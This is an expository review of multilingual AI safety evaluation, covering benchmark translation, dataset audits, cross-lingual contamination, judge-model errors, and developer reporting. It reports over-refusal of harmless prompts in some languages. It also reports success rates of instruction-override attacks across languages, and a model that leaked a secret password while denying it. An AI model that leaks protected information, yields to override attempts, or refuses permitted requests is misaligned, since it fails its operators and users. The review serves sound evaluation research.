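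Translation errors matter most when they could explain a gap between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares how much a model loses from safety training in different languages. It rules out translation errors as the explanation for the gap, partly because translation quality varied so little. On one automatic measure, the best and worst languages were only about 0.06 apart, "far smaller" than the gap in losses from safety training. But the two gaps are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The team also had native speakers rate 50 prompts per language, which is a sounder check.

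Small samples are another difficulty. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), none of the answers to 75 English prompts were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers in five other languages. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the more detailed results are less reliable. The 24% rate for one group of Yoruba prompts is based on six answers that software labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked. The paper recommends treating its figures as a lower bound because English-centred guard models have had more trouble with fully localised prompts. That is plausible, but mistranslated prompts and wrong labels can also raise the rate.

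### A reasoning model plans the translation

The cheapest approach is to have language models do nearly all the work. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, to plan the translation of seven English test sets into 11 languages. Four of the sets test safety, one contains real conversations and two contain maths problems. The process had four steps:

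1. The reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote three sets of instructions for a translator. One stressed format, one stressed the meaning that each test depends on, and one stressed fluency.
2. Five other models translated 70 items into Thai under each set of instructions, which gave 1,050 attempted translations.
3. The team chose GPT-5-mini with the instructions that stressed meaning. It produced 68 usable translations out of 70. GPT-5.1 produced 70, but the whole collection would have cost about 145 dollars instead of 97.
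4. Software checked the format of the results. For the two sets where the team recorded repairs, GPT-4o translated the failed items again from the English.

The collection has 2,113 items, or 23,243 translations. Human translation and review would have cost about 232,000 dollars at the 10 dollars per prompt assumed earlier.

The repair step mattered because dropping the harmful items that models decline to translate makes the translated test milder than the English one. Al Sahili and colleagues recorded 978 failures in the two sets and reduced them to four, which they report as 99.94% coverage. GPT-4o was an odd choice for the repairs, since some of its failures in the Thai trial had looked like refusals. Its first pass fixed only 392 of the 978.

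Coverage here means that a translation exists in the right format. A later check of all seven sets found 274 items, 1.2% of those checked, that were still in English. The team also had a smaller model, Gemma 3, label each prompt as harmful or harmless without seeing its other versions. Of the prompts it labeled harmful in English, it labeled 6.7% harmless in translation. But Gemma makes many mistakes even in English, where it matched the original labels on only 88.7% of prompts. Its accuracy on the translations was at most 3.5 percentage points lower, so translation probably changed the correct label of only a few percent of prompts.

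An error of that size wouldn't explain the largest differences the team found. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English and 69.5% in Turkish. But Qwen 2.5 7B refused 6.4% of the harmless requests in English and 13.0% in Chinese, a gap small enough for translation errors to matter. Translation errors are also more likely to matter in XSTest because a single word can separate a safe request from an unsafe one.

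No human has verified the translations yet. The team plans to have bilingual reviewers check 15 items per language, which would catch a systematic problem but could easily miss rare ones.

### LinguaSafe

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that the Apertus team later used, combines all three methods. It has 45,000 entries in the 12 languages listed earlier, including Hungarian, which previous safety datasets had largely omitted.

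For the adapted entries, software or a language model first translated an English prompt. A model then checked the translation for errors, including changes to the risk it tested, and rewrote it if it scored too low. Finally, people reviewed the result and changed names, currencies and idioms to suit the place. In samples of 500, plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of Bengali prompts and 36% of Malay ones. After the full process, the rates were 12% and 3%.

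The instructions also introduced a bias, because reviewers could make a prompt more harmful than the original but never less. This rule protects against softening, the more common worry, but some adapted prompts may be more harmful than their English sources, which would make models look worse in other languages.

For native material, the team collected posts from forums and social media with help from native speakers, then used two guard models to pick out the harmful ones. Harmful posts that the models missed were therefore likely to be left out, and guard models probably miss more in languages they were trained on less.

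In one kind of test, models picked out the unsafe prompts from a list of five, and in the other they answered the prompts. Ning and colleagues combined the results into a vulnerability score, where lower is better. The table gives selected scores. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

| Model | English | Arabic | Vietnamese | Hungarian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 18.9 | 18.7 | 30.5 | 24.5 |
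| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 33.2 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 23.4 |

Ning and colleagues write that most models did significantly better in English. Eight of the nine models did better in English than their average for the other languages, but English was the single best language for only four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Arabic, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese than in English, though it also refused or flagged many harmless prompts in Arabic and Thai. Claude had the lowest overall score, which the paper lists as 12.0, but its listed scores by language average 15.5.

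GPT-4o and Claude both did worst in Hungarian, which has more web text than Bengali or Malay. The models may be weak in Hungarian, or the Hungarian prompts may be harder. Ning and colleagues don't give the number of translated, adapted and native prompts in each language, so readers can't tell whether Hungarian had more of the difficult kind. Mixing these kinds gives a broader test but makes comparisons between languages unreliable unless each language has the same mix.

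### A set written in Albanian

Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) had the prompts for *AlbanianLLMSafety* written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers, instead of translating them. The set has 2,951 prompts in 11 categories, with at least 200 in each. Self-harm is the largest, with 395. Depending on the category, writers imagined either a young or vulnerable person asking for help or someone with bad intentions. They kept the prompts to a length that people really type, averaging under nine tokens.

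A project manager removed duplicates and checked that each prompt clearly belonged to one category. Limiting prompts to one category makes results easy to sort but excludes requests that combine categories, such as family violence and self-harm, as real requests often do. The prompts are also in Standard Albanian and leave out the Gheg and Tosk dialects and local slang. Zaghouani and colleagues call this a significant gap, because people often express harm in informal speech.

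Each prompt comes with an English version from Google Translate that nobody systematically corrected. Using both versions to compare a model in Albanian and English would be no more reliable than using a set translated from English, because the translation errors would be in the English prompts instead, especially for idioms.

### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French

A dataset may use good methods in one language and poor ones in another, so Onuoha and colleagues audited each language's portion, or slice, separately. They examined 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. The slices came from 21 resources, which they count as 20 datasets because one resource only retested existing prompts. The 20 include NaijaOffens, a Hausa set that its makers never released, although Onuoha and colleagues write elsewhere that they dropped it.

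For each slice they recorded 31 facts, such as who wrote the items and whether anyone had checked them. They compared the papers' claims with the methods sections and the files actually available. They looked for six kinds of gap:

- Provenance: the items don't come from where a reader would think. Some descriptions of TukaBench, a test set for African languages, imply native writing, but its makers wrote the prompts in English, machine-translated them and had speakers edit the result.
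- Agreement: the paper gives no measure of how often labellers agreed in that language. Only six of the 25 slices had one.
- Access: people can't get the data, or can't get all of it. TukaBench's paper describes 986 Hausa items, but its makers had released 300.
- Coverage: the slice leaves out types of harm.
- Reuse: apparently separate datasets contain the same text. Four Swahili sets drew on the same pool of tweets, so a model that passes two of them hasn't passed two independent tests.
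- Measured quality: a study's own figures show that one language came out worse than another.

Provenance and access were worse for Swahili than for French and worst for Hausa, but agreement between labellers was worst for Swahili. The usual measure, kappa, is 0 when labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.75 for one Hausa set and 0.13 for a Kenyan set on extreme speech. Onuoha and colleagues blame the low Kenyan score on the categories, which came from a scheme for comparing countries and may not match distinctions that Kenyans make. They also accept that some teams had good reason not to measure agreement, since doing so requires more people to read abusive text.

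The clearest comparison between languages comes from *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for guard models in ten African languages. Experts wrote the original queries in English, and language models turned them into safety policies and conversations. The team then machine-translated both and set a pass mark of 70 for translation quality. Swahili scored 93.30 on the policies and 96.99 on the conversations. Hausa scored 93.31 on the conversations but 66.37 on the policies, which stayed in the published set despite falling below the pass mark.

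Al Sahili and colleagues warn that automatic scores aren't always comparable across languages, so the Hausa figure could in principle come from the scoring software, though the high score for Hausa conversations makes this less likely. Both languages went through the same process, including a check of 20 sampled pairs in each by one native speaker, and it wasn't enough for Hausa. Poor translation also affects what the benchmark measures, because a guard model that misapplies a badly translated policy may be following the text it received.

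The coverage gaps are the most worrying. The table shows where each type of harm appears in the audited sets. "Native" includes both posts that researchers collected and prompts they commissioned.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | native | native | native and translated |
| Harassment | native | native | native and translated |
| Self-harm | none | adapted only | native and translated |
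| Extremism | none | native, in part | translated only |
| Sexual content | translated only | adapted only | native and translated |
| Misinformation | machine-written or translated only | native | translated only |

No Hausa or Swahili test set had native material on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had nothing on self-harm at all. People often talk about both subjects indirectly, so a translated prompt may miss the phrases that someone in danger would use. A shortage of text doesn't fully explain these gaps. Swahili has native material on misinformation, which French lacks, because researchers built a set around an election. The Albanian project produced nearly 400 self-harm prompts for a language with far fewer speakers than Swahili, which suggests that a small team can fill such a gap.

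Longer conversations are also scarce. UbuntuGuard was the only source of them on these harms in Hausa or Swahili, and language models wrote them. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study of commercial models in low-resource African languages, in which single harmful requests now rarely drew harmful answers, but longer conversations did in about 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language. They suggest that developers fixed the problems they had data to test for, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

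Only one person rated each slice in the audit, and the team didn't measure how often two raters would agree, a fault they found in other work. They also think they probably missed some Hausa and Swahili sets. An empty cell in the table therefore means only that they found nothing, though a developer looking for test data would probably find nothing either. They mainly advise dataset makers to publish a table with the size, origin and checks for each language. Such a table would also make coverage claims in system cards easier to judge.

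### When a model has seen the English original

Translating a test may not protect it from contamination by leaked questions, because multilingual models can carry what they memorised from one language to another, even if they have never seen the translated wording.

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two models on translated copies of three English tests, then gave them the English originals. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a general-knowledge test rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish copy, and to 66.2% after training on the Japanese one. On maths questions, training on the Spanish copy raised its accuracy from 42.0% to 94.0%. Checks that look for matching text caught some models trained on the English questions but almost none of those trained on translations.

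Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested the same idea with Arabic and four newer or smaller models. All four scored 3 to 11 points higher on the English general-knowledge test. One standard check for contamination did no better than chance, and another gave a strong signal only for Llama. The score gains were inconsistent on a reading test, where the passage supplies the answer and memory helps less.

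Both teams also tried to detect translated contamination. Yao and colleagues replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the question, but confuses one that has memorised which answers are right. Abbas and colleagues checked whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. After contamination, agreement rose sharply in two of the models but only modestly in Mistral, whose test score had risen most. A model can also be consistent because it knows the answer, so consistency can suggest contamination but can't confirm it.

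Safety testers face the reverse problem, because the English originals are public and the test is a translation. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that models can recall memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including low-resource ones. Neither contamination experiment tested refusals, which have no answer key to memorise. But if a developer's refusal training included a published English set, a model could learn to decline those requests, and perhaps their translations, without becoming safer on new ones. Yao and colleagues found that memorised answers generally carried over more strongly between English and European languages than between English and Asian ones. If refusals behave the same way, a contaminated test would overstate a model's safety more in Spanish than in Korean, and part of the difference between its scores in the two languages would come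 from memorisation.

All seven sources that Al Sahili and colleagues translated were already public in English, and LinguaSafe's adapted entries also came from published English sets. Native-written prompts are less likely to be in training text at first, but they lose this advantage once they are on the web. Zaghouani and colleagues provide their Albanian prompts only on request, which counts as an access gap under the audit's criteria but also makes the prompts less likely to enter training text. A team could publish a sample in each language so that speakers can judge its quality, and keep the rest private for testing.

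## Grading answers in many languages

To decide whether a model's answer to a test question is safe, testers can ask people who speak the language, use another language model as a judge, or translate the answer into English and grade the translation. All three methods produce errors, often more in some languages than in others. A gap between a model's scores in Swahili and English may therefore come partly from the grading.

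### Human raters, model judges and translated answers

A fluent rater can recognise a local insult or a veiled threat that software would miss, but raters disagree about borderline answers. Four people reviewed Korean answers in the joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Vij and colleagues report that the reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and that the same person sometimes changed a label on a second reading.

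Raters of different languages may also apply different standards. In that exercise, the English rater found an answer about disabling copyright protection too vague to help anyone, while the French rater thought a similar answer was detailed enough to act on. If this happened often, the model would look less safe in French without behaving any differently. The Cantonese rater judged answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a request meant to test copyright violations no longer asked for anything illegal.

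A model judge is cheaper and can apply the same instructions in every language, but only as well as it reads each one. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites research in 28 languages in which model judges had trouble with harm that depends on context, such as bias and everyday slights. Judges can also react to irrelevant details. In the joint test, the judge passed an English story about a man with a Western name who defends his town with illegal ammunition. It rejected the Farsi version, in which the man had an Afghan name, because the story "implicitly" endorsed illegal weapons.

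Testing a judge is difficult too. *MM-Eval* (2024) has 914 safety items in ten languages, each pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one, and a good judge should prefer the safe one. The unsafe answers came from Google Translate, while a language model wrote the safe ones directly and more fluently. The team argues that this doesn't affect the test, since the safe answers are better in both safety and fluency, but a judge that merely preferred fluent writing would still get a high score.

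Translating answers before grading them lets the judge work in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compares labels for the same answers before and after translation. The labels matched for 94.7% of the answers to requests in Haitian Creole, 83.1% in Swahili, 82.7% in Lao and 72.4% in Igbo. Translation raised the share labelled harmful in all four languages, but the rise was statistically distinguishable from chance only in Igbo and Swahili. In Igbo, the share rose from 46.6% to 57.1%, because 31 of the 163 labels changed from safe to harmful and 14 changed from harmful to safe.

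The judge may have missed harm in the Igbo answers that it could recognise only in English, or the translation software may have turned broken Igbo into clearer instructions than the model had given. Deciding between these explanations would require labels from Igbo speakers.

Some developers choose a grading method separately for each language. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere's team tested safety in nine languages and translated the answers for some of them, based on which method had worked better on a small set of examples. This probably gives the best available grade in each language. But it weakens the team's claim that using the same prompts in every language allows direct comparisons, because the grading differs.

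### The joint test in ten languages

The joint test is unusually open about where people and a model judge disagreed. Government AI safety institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early account from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as lead authors.

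The institutes did the work in the months before February 2025, using two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Both models are now old, and the institutes published their results only under the labels Model A and Model B, so the exercise is more useful for studying evaluation methods than for judging any particular product.

The 699 English prompts covered five categories of harm and came from three existing sets. AILuminate, a test by the industry group MLCommons, supplied 400 on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. AnswerCarefully, a Japanese set, supplied 48 more on privacy, and Meta's CyberSecEval supplied the 251 attempts to override a model's instructions.

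Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. Speakers of each language labelled the same answers, usually with little cross-checking, and their labels determined the reported safety scores.

Raters labelled 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's as acceptable on average. Model A scored above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%, and neither scored more than about 10 to 15 points lower in any language than in English. Safeguards against attempts to override instructions were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. Safeguards on intellectual property were the strongest in most languages.

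The table lists how often the judge and the raters disagreed, with another result for each language.

| Language | Raters from | Disagreement | Another reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% | override attempts succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model and 33% against the other (26.3% and 23% in English) |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | some answers too garbled to understand |
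| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | 65% and 67% acceptable on override attempts |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | 21 of 496 cases acceptable in English but not in Farsi |
| French | France | 8.3% | about 1 point from English on average |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | 98 override attempts succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less | unacceptable answers about as common as in English |
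| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less | safeguards generally weaker than in English |
| Swahili | Kenya | 5% or less | the two models up to 31 points apart in a category |
| English | probably Singapore | 5% or less | privacy 8 and 14 points below the best other language |

The disagreement rates aren't strictly comparable because the Cantonese and Farsi sets didn't include override attempts, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where they were tested.

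The rates also seem to mix two kinds of disagreement. In French, the judge and the raters agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 97% of the time, but disagreed on whether it was a refusal about 8% of the time, close to the 8.3% in the table. The Japanese team published full counts for the 400 AILuminate prompts:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the raters | 81 | 30 |
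| Of these, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Refusals that the judge didn't recognise | 85 | 74 |

Nearly three-quarters of these disagreements were about refusals. In Farsi, the judge recognised refusals only at the start of an answer, but the models often gave an explanation first. The institutes suggest that the models avoided blunt refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean because bluntness can seem impolite. Disagreements about refusals affect a refusal rate but not a count of unsafe answers.

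More seriously, the judge missed 49% of the unacceptable Japanese answers from the first model and 63% from the second, even though it agreed with the raters on acceptability 90% and 95% of the time. When most answers are safe, a judge can agree with raters on nearly all of them and still miss most of the harmful ones.

Across languages, the judge most often made mistakes when an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one French case, a model instructed to keep a password secret declined to reveal it, then stated the password while denying that it was the right one. The judge graded the answer as a refusal.

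The raters could see the judge's labels and which model had written each answer, so some of them may have deferred to the judge. In the Japanese counts, they agreed with the judge on all 52 answers it marked unacceptable. Either the judge was right about all 52 or the raters were reluctant to overrule it. The Japanese team recommends hiding the labels and model names from raters in future.

### How a judge can hide or invent a gap

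A judge that misses more unsafe answers in one language than in another distorts the comparison between them. Let $p$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $c$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks unsafe. The rate it reports is

$$\text{reported rate} = c\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge raises no false alarms ($f = 0$) and catches 90% of unsafe answers in English but only 45% in Swahili, about the rate measured in Japanese. The table applies these rates to two invented models, with 1,000 harmful requests in each language.

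| | Truly unsafe, English | Truly unsafe, Swahili | Reported, English | Reported, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 | 200 | 90 | 90 |
| Second model | 100 | 100 | 90 | 45 |

The first model gives unsafe answers twice as often in Swahili as in English, but the judge's results show no gap. The second gives them equally often in both languages, but appears to give them half as often in Swahili. False alarms can instead make a model look less safe in Swahili than it is. If the judge caught 90% of unsafe answers in both languages but wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers in English and 8% in Swahili, the second model's measured rate of unsafe answers would be 9.9% in English and 16.2% in Swahili.

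Missed unsafe answers could explain why Zhang and colleagues found that some models do worst in English. Their judge rated 22.0% of Grok's answers unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. If the true rate were 22.0% in both languages, the judge would have missed about 44% of the unsafe Bengali answers. The joint test's judge missed at least that share in Japanese. Zhang's team had humans check 300 labels, or 30 in Bengali if they were spread evenly over the ten languages, which is too few to rule out a miss rate that high.

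Testers can correct the reported rate if they know how often the judge is wrong in each language:

$$p = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{c - f}$$

For the first invented model in Swahili, this gives 9% divided by 0.45, which is the true rate of 20%. But testers have to estimate $c$ from answers that people have labelled. If those include only 20 unsafe Swahili answers and the judge caught nine, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 66%, and the corrected rate from 14% to 35%. A correction based on one model may not work for another, since the Japanese judge caught 51% of one model's unacceptable answers and 37% of the other's.

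The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating a judge separately in each language and cultural context. In practice, human checks often cover much less. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests models that use software tools, in English and four other languages. One native speaker labelled 83 cases, all in Portuguese, without knowing which model had produced them. This blinding is good practice, but the labels show very little about the judge's accuracy in Hindi.

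### Answers that are safe only because they are useless

A model may give few harmful answers in a language because it barely understands it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares how often harmful requests succeed in English and Yoruba. For GPT-4o Mini, the rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. For Aya 101, it was 35 points lower in Yoruba, but the study doesn't count this as better safety because the model understood so little Yoruba, scoring 0.28 for comprehension. It treats the lower rates for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B the same way.

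When asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's biological father, one model in the joint test produced barely readable text that seemed to describe him as a film star. The answer disclosed nothing true, so a grader looking only for harm would pass it. The Telugu rater thought the models should have responded to most of the Telugu prompts by admitting they didn't understand the language, but they hardly ever did.

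Many answers were also in the wrong language. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of answers to the Japanese AILuminate prompts were in English. One of the two models answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. A score labelled "Telugu" may therefore mostly measure English answers, which a Telugu speaker may not be able to read. Al Sahili and colleagues checked for this and found that both of their models answered in the prompt's language at least 94.6% of the time.

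Testers have to decide how to count useless answers, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model answers 200 harmful requests, and 16 answers are unsafe, 40 are gibberish or off the point, and 144 are safe and sensible:

- If gibberish counts as safe, the unsafe rate is 16 out of 200, or 8%.
- If testers leave gibberish out, it is 16 out of 160, or 10%.
- If gibberish counts as a failure, the failure rate is 56 out of 200, or 28%.

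Leaving out gibberish answers can make two languages' scores hard to compare, because the scores may be based on different requests. A model is more likely to produce gibberish on requests it understands poorly, so the 160 requests that remain are probably the easier ones.

Reporting useless answers as a separate category avoids most of this. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives its judge three labels: safe, unsafe, and invalid, which covers answers that are irrelevant or don't form a natural sentence. The institutes that ran the joint test added a "not applicable" label partway through and recommend more detailed ones. Separate labels would also let readers recalculate the score with whichever rule they prefer.

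### When the measure changes the ranking

Even with perfect labels, two reasonable measures can rank the same models differently. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports safety in 50 languages on a scale that gives an answer 5 points if it is safe, 4 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is unsafe, then divides the total by the maximum possible. The team wanted to reward safe help over bare refusal. A model that refused everything would score 80%, while one that gave safe help 85% of the time and unsafe answers 15% of the time would score 85%. The refusing model would rank first if models were ranked by fewest unsafe answers, with 0% against 15%. The scale also has no category for gibberish, which might score higher than a clear refusal if the judge counted it as safe.

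Ranking models by the size of their language gap can also mislead. *AfriGuard* (2026) tests how well models tell safe from unsafe content in African languages and English, and finds that models better at recognising unsafe intent often had larger gaps. As with a gap target, a small gap may only mean that a model does poorly in English too. The study also splits the gap into missed harmful content and wrongly flagged harmless content, which need different fixes.

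Some studies keep only the requests that a model handled safely in English, then measure how often it fails on them in other languages. This is useful for finding out how much of a model's English safety carries over, but it can give a better score to a less safe model. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to the same 30 of 100 requests in English and Swahili, while another is safe on all 100 in English and fails on 10 in Swahili. The first model's failure rate on this measure is 0% and the second's is 10%, although the second is much safer in both languages.

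The measure can also show a gap between languages where none exists, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering any harmful request unsafely in any language. Testers send it 1,000 harmful requests in English, drop the 100 or so that got unsafe answers, and send the remaining 900 in Swahili. About 90 get unsafe answers, so the unsafe rate is about 10% in Swahili but 0% in English, because the testers removed every English failure. Sending the 900 again in English would also produce about 90 unsafe answers. Testers can avoid this by using one English run to select requests and a second to measure the English rate.

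An October 2026 study of ten models in 79 languages used a measure of this kind. It appears to be the research summarised in *Global Security Blind Spots* by Welo Data, which sells language data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in language gaps. When the researchers estimated the same quantity in three ways, nine of the ten models changed rank. This result is more credible because it doesn't serve the company's interest. The changes may have been small, since models with similar scores can easily swap places, but a buyer relying on one of these rankings could have chosen a different model using another ranking from the same data.

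The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to report results by language, type of harm and rater disagreement rather than as one score. It would also help if researchers published each answer's label, so that others could calculate the measure they need.

### How many answers a claim about one language needs

The uncertainty in a score for one language depends on the number of requests in that language, however many the whole test has. One common way to express it is the Wilson interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses for unsafe answers. If testers find a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers unsafe, the 95% interval is

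$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Requests in the language | Interval if 10% of answers are unsafe | Interval if no answers are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% | 0% to 0.8% |
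| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0% to 0.4% |

To claim that fewer than 1% of a model's answers in a language are unsafe, a developer would need to test about 380 requests without a failure.

Many published figures rest on few answers per language. The DeepSeek test had 9,330 questions, an average of about 187 per language, with fewer in less common languages because the team translated only a sample for them. Neuwinger and colleagues began with 200 harmful requests, but judging by their percentages, they scored about 193 answers per model in Bengali and only about 75 in Basque. The true rate behind Apertus 8B's 20.0% in Basque could therefore be anywhere from 12.5% to 30.4%. That is still clearly worse than its 5.2% in Bengali, where the interval runs from 2.8% to 9.3%, but samples this small can't reliably show small differences.

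In the joint test, the Japanese team found one model slightly safer in Japanese than in English. On the 48 AnswerCarefully prompts, 91.7% of its answers were acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

Comparing two languages takes more requests than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly

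$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

requests in each language. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430, while telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800. Few safety tests come near the second figure in any language.

Asking the same requests in both languages usually helps, because testers can look only at those where the results differ. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, none of the 75 English answers were unsafe, against five in Tagalog and eight in Swahili. If language made no difference, the five Tagalog differences would all go the same way about 6% of the time, and the eight Swahili ones about 0.8% of the time. Only the Swahili result is fairly convincing on its own. Al Sahili and colleagues instead redrew the prompts at random many times, keeping each prompt's results in the two languages together, and confirmed that Qwen 2.5 7B refused more harmless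 requests in each of the 11 other languages than in English.

Testing many languages creates false alarms. If 78 languages are each compared with English at the 5% level, about four will appear different by chance even if none are. *Lumen-bench* adjusts for this across its four languages. It compares each of 30 models with itself across languages on identical scenarios, and with a neutral instruction it finds support for a gap only in Hindi and Spanish.

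None of these intervals include the judge's own errors. To estimate a judge's catch rate in a language to within about 10 points, people need to label around 100 unsafe answers. If 5% of answers are unsafe, they have to read about 2,000, which would cost $4,000 at the $2 per rating assumed earlier. Testers can reduce this number by having people check most of the answers the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the two groups by their true sizes. The random sample still has to be large, because the unsafe answers the judge missed are among those it didn't flag.

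## What developers report and what goes untested

A developer can neglect a language at the testing stage in three ways:

- It runs no safety test in the language.
- It runs a test but doesn't publish the result.
- It publishes a figure that merges the language with others, so readers can't tell how the model did in that language.

Not testing a language at all is the most dangerous case for its speakers, because failures may go unnoticed. A company that leaves its results unpublished or merges them across languages can at least fix the problems it finds. People who count published reports usually can't tell an untested language from one whose results were not published.

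### What the surveys counted

Yong and colleagues made the most useful count of developers' reports, covering 24 of the top models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only five of the 24 came with an account of multilingual safety training and red-teaming, so at least 15 widely multilingual models had no such account. Some of their developers may have done the work without reporting it. The count also leaves out top models released without any report.

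Research papers also focus mostly on English. In the same survey, about 78% of safety papers from 2020 to 2024 covered no other language. The imbalance was greatest in research on general alignment methods and deliberate attacks. Almost no research on privacy or policy covered other languages.

The survey's method could make its estimate of the English share too high or too low. Yong and colleagues searched for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", then dropped the 28% of nearly 300 papers that were about something else. The search probably missed some non-English work, because a paper on hate speech in one language may use neither word. But they searched only the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which they chose because they expected the widest range of languages there, and machine-learning conferences may be even more English-centred.

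Two reviews from 2026 add detail but no new count to compare with these. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) identify the shortage of datasets and biases in evaluation as continuing problems, and they put their extracted data online in a form that can be continuously updated. Lemofouet and colleagues chose their 50 studies from about 1,500 records and excluded English-only papers, so their review can't show whether the English share has changed. Fifty studies from several years is still few compared with the 118 English-only papers that one society's venues published in 2024, although the two teams used different search rules.

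Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for other multilingual regions. More benchmarks now exist for other regions. For example, SEALSBench has 266,000 prompts in nine South-East Asian languages, and LinguaSafe includes Thai. A developer that doesn't test safety in Thai can't easily blame a lack of benchmarks, but that is still a partly valid reason for not testing in Hausa, as the audit of Hausa, Swahili and French datasets also showed.

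The review cites a 2025 study in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave false advice in Hausa that presented toxic local products as safe for people. A standard test of refusals would probably have missed this failure, because someone who asks whether a product is safe isn't making a harmful request. The failure is therefore consistent with the same model's very low rate of unsafe answers (0.4%) in Neuwinger and colleagues' test. A developer can test a language this way and still miss the harm most likely to occur in it.

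### The languages in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists seven languages for its basic safety tests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The tests use single messages in 16 policy areas, some of them harmful requests and the others harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

Anthropic ran the tests on Opus 5 in two settings. Through the API, which other companies use to build on Claude, the model had no added instructions, and it gave a harmless response to 96.34% of the harmful requests and refused 0.09% of the harmless ones. On Claude's own website, where Anthropic adds standing instructions, the figures were 98.54% and 0.47%. Each figure covers all seven languages together, and the discussion of the results doesn't compare languages.

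The company publishes much more about language when it measures other things.

| What Anthropic measured | Languages | Form of the published result |
|---|---|---|
| knowledge, relative to English | 15 | a score for each language |
| values that Claude expresses | 20 | comparisons between languages |
| safety on single messages, Opus 5 | 7 | one figure for all seven |
| safety in longer conversations, Opus 5 | none named | one figure for each type of harm |
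| harder single-message tests, Opus 4.6 | English only | one figure |

A customer can look up how well Claude answers knowledge questions in Yoruba, but not how safely it responds to a Yoruba speaker who mentions suicide.

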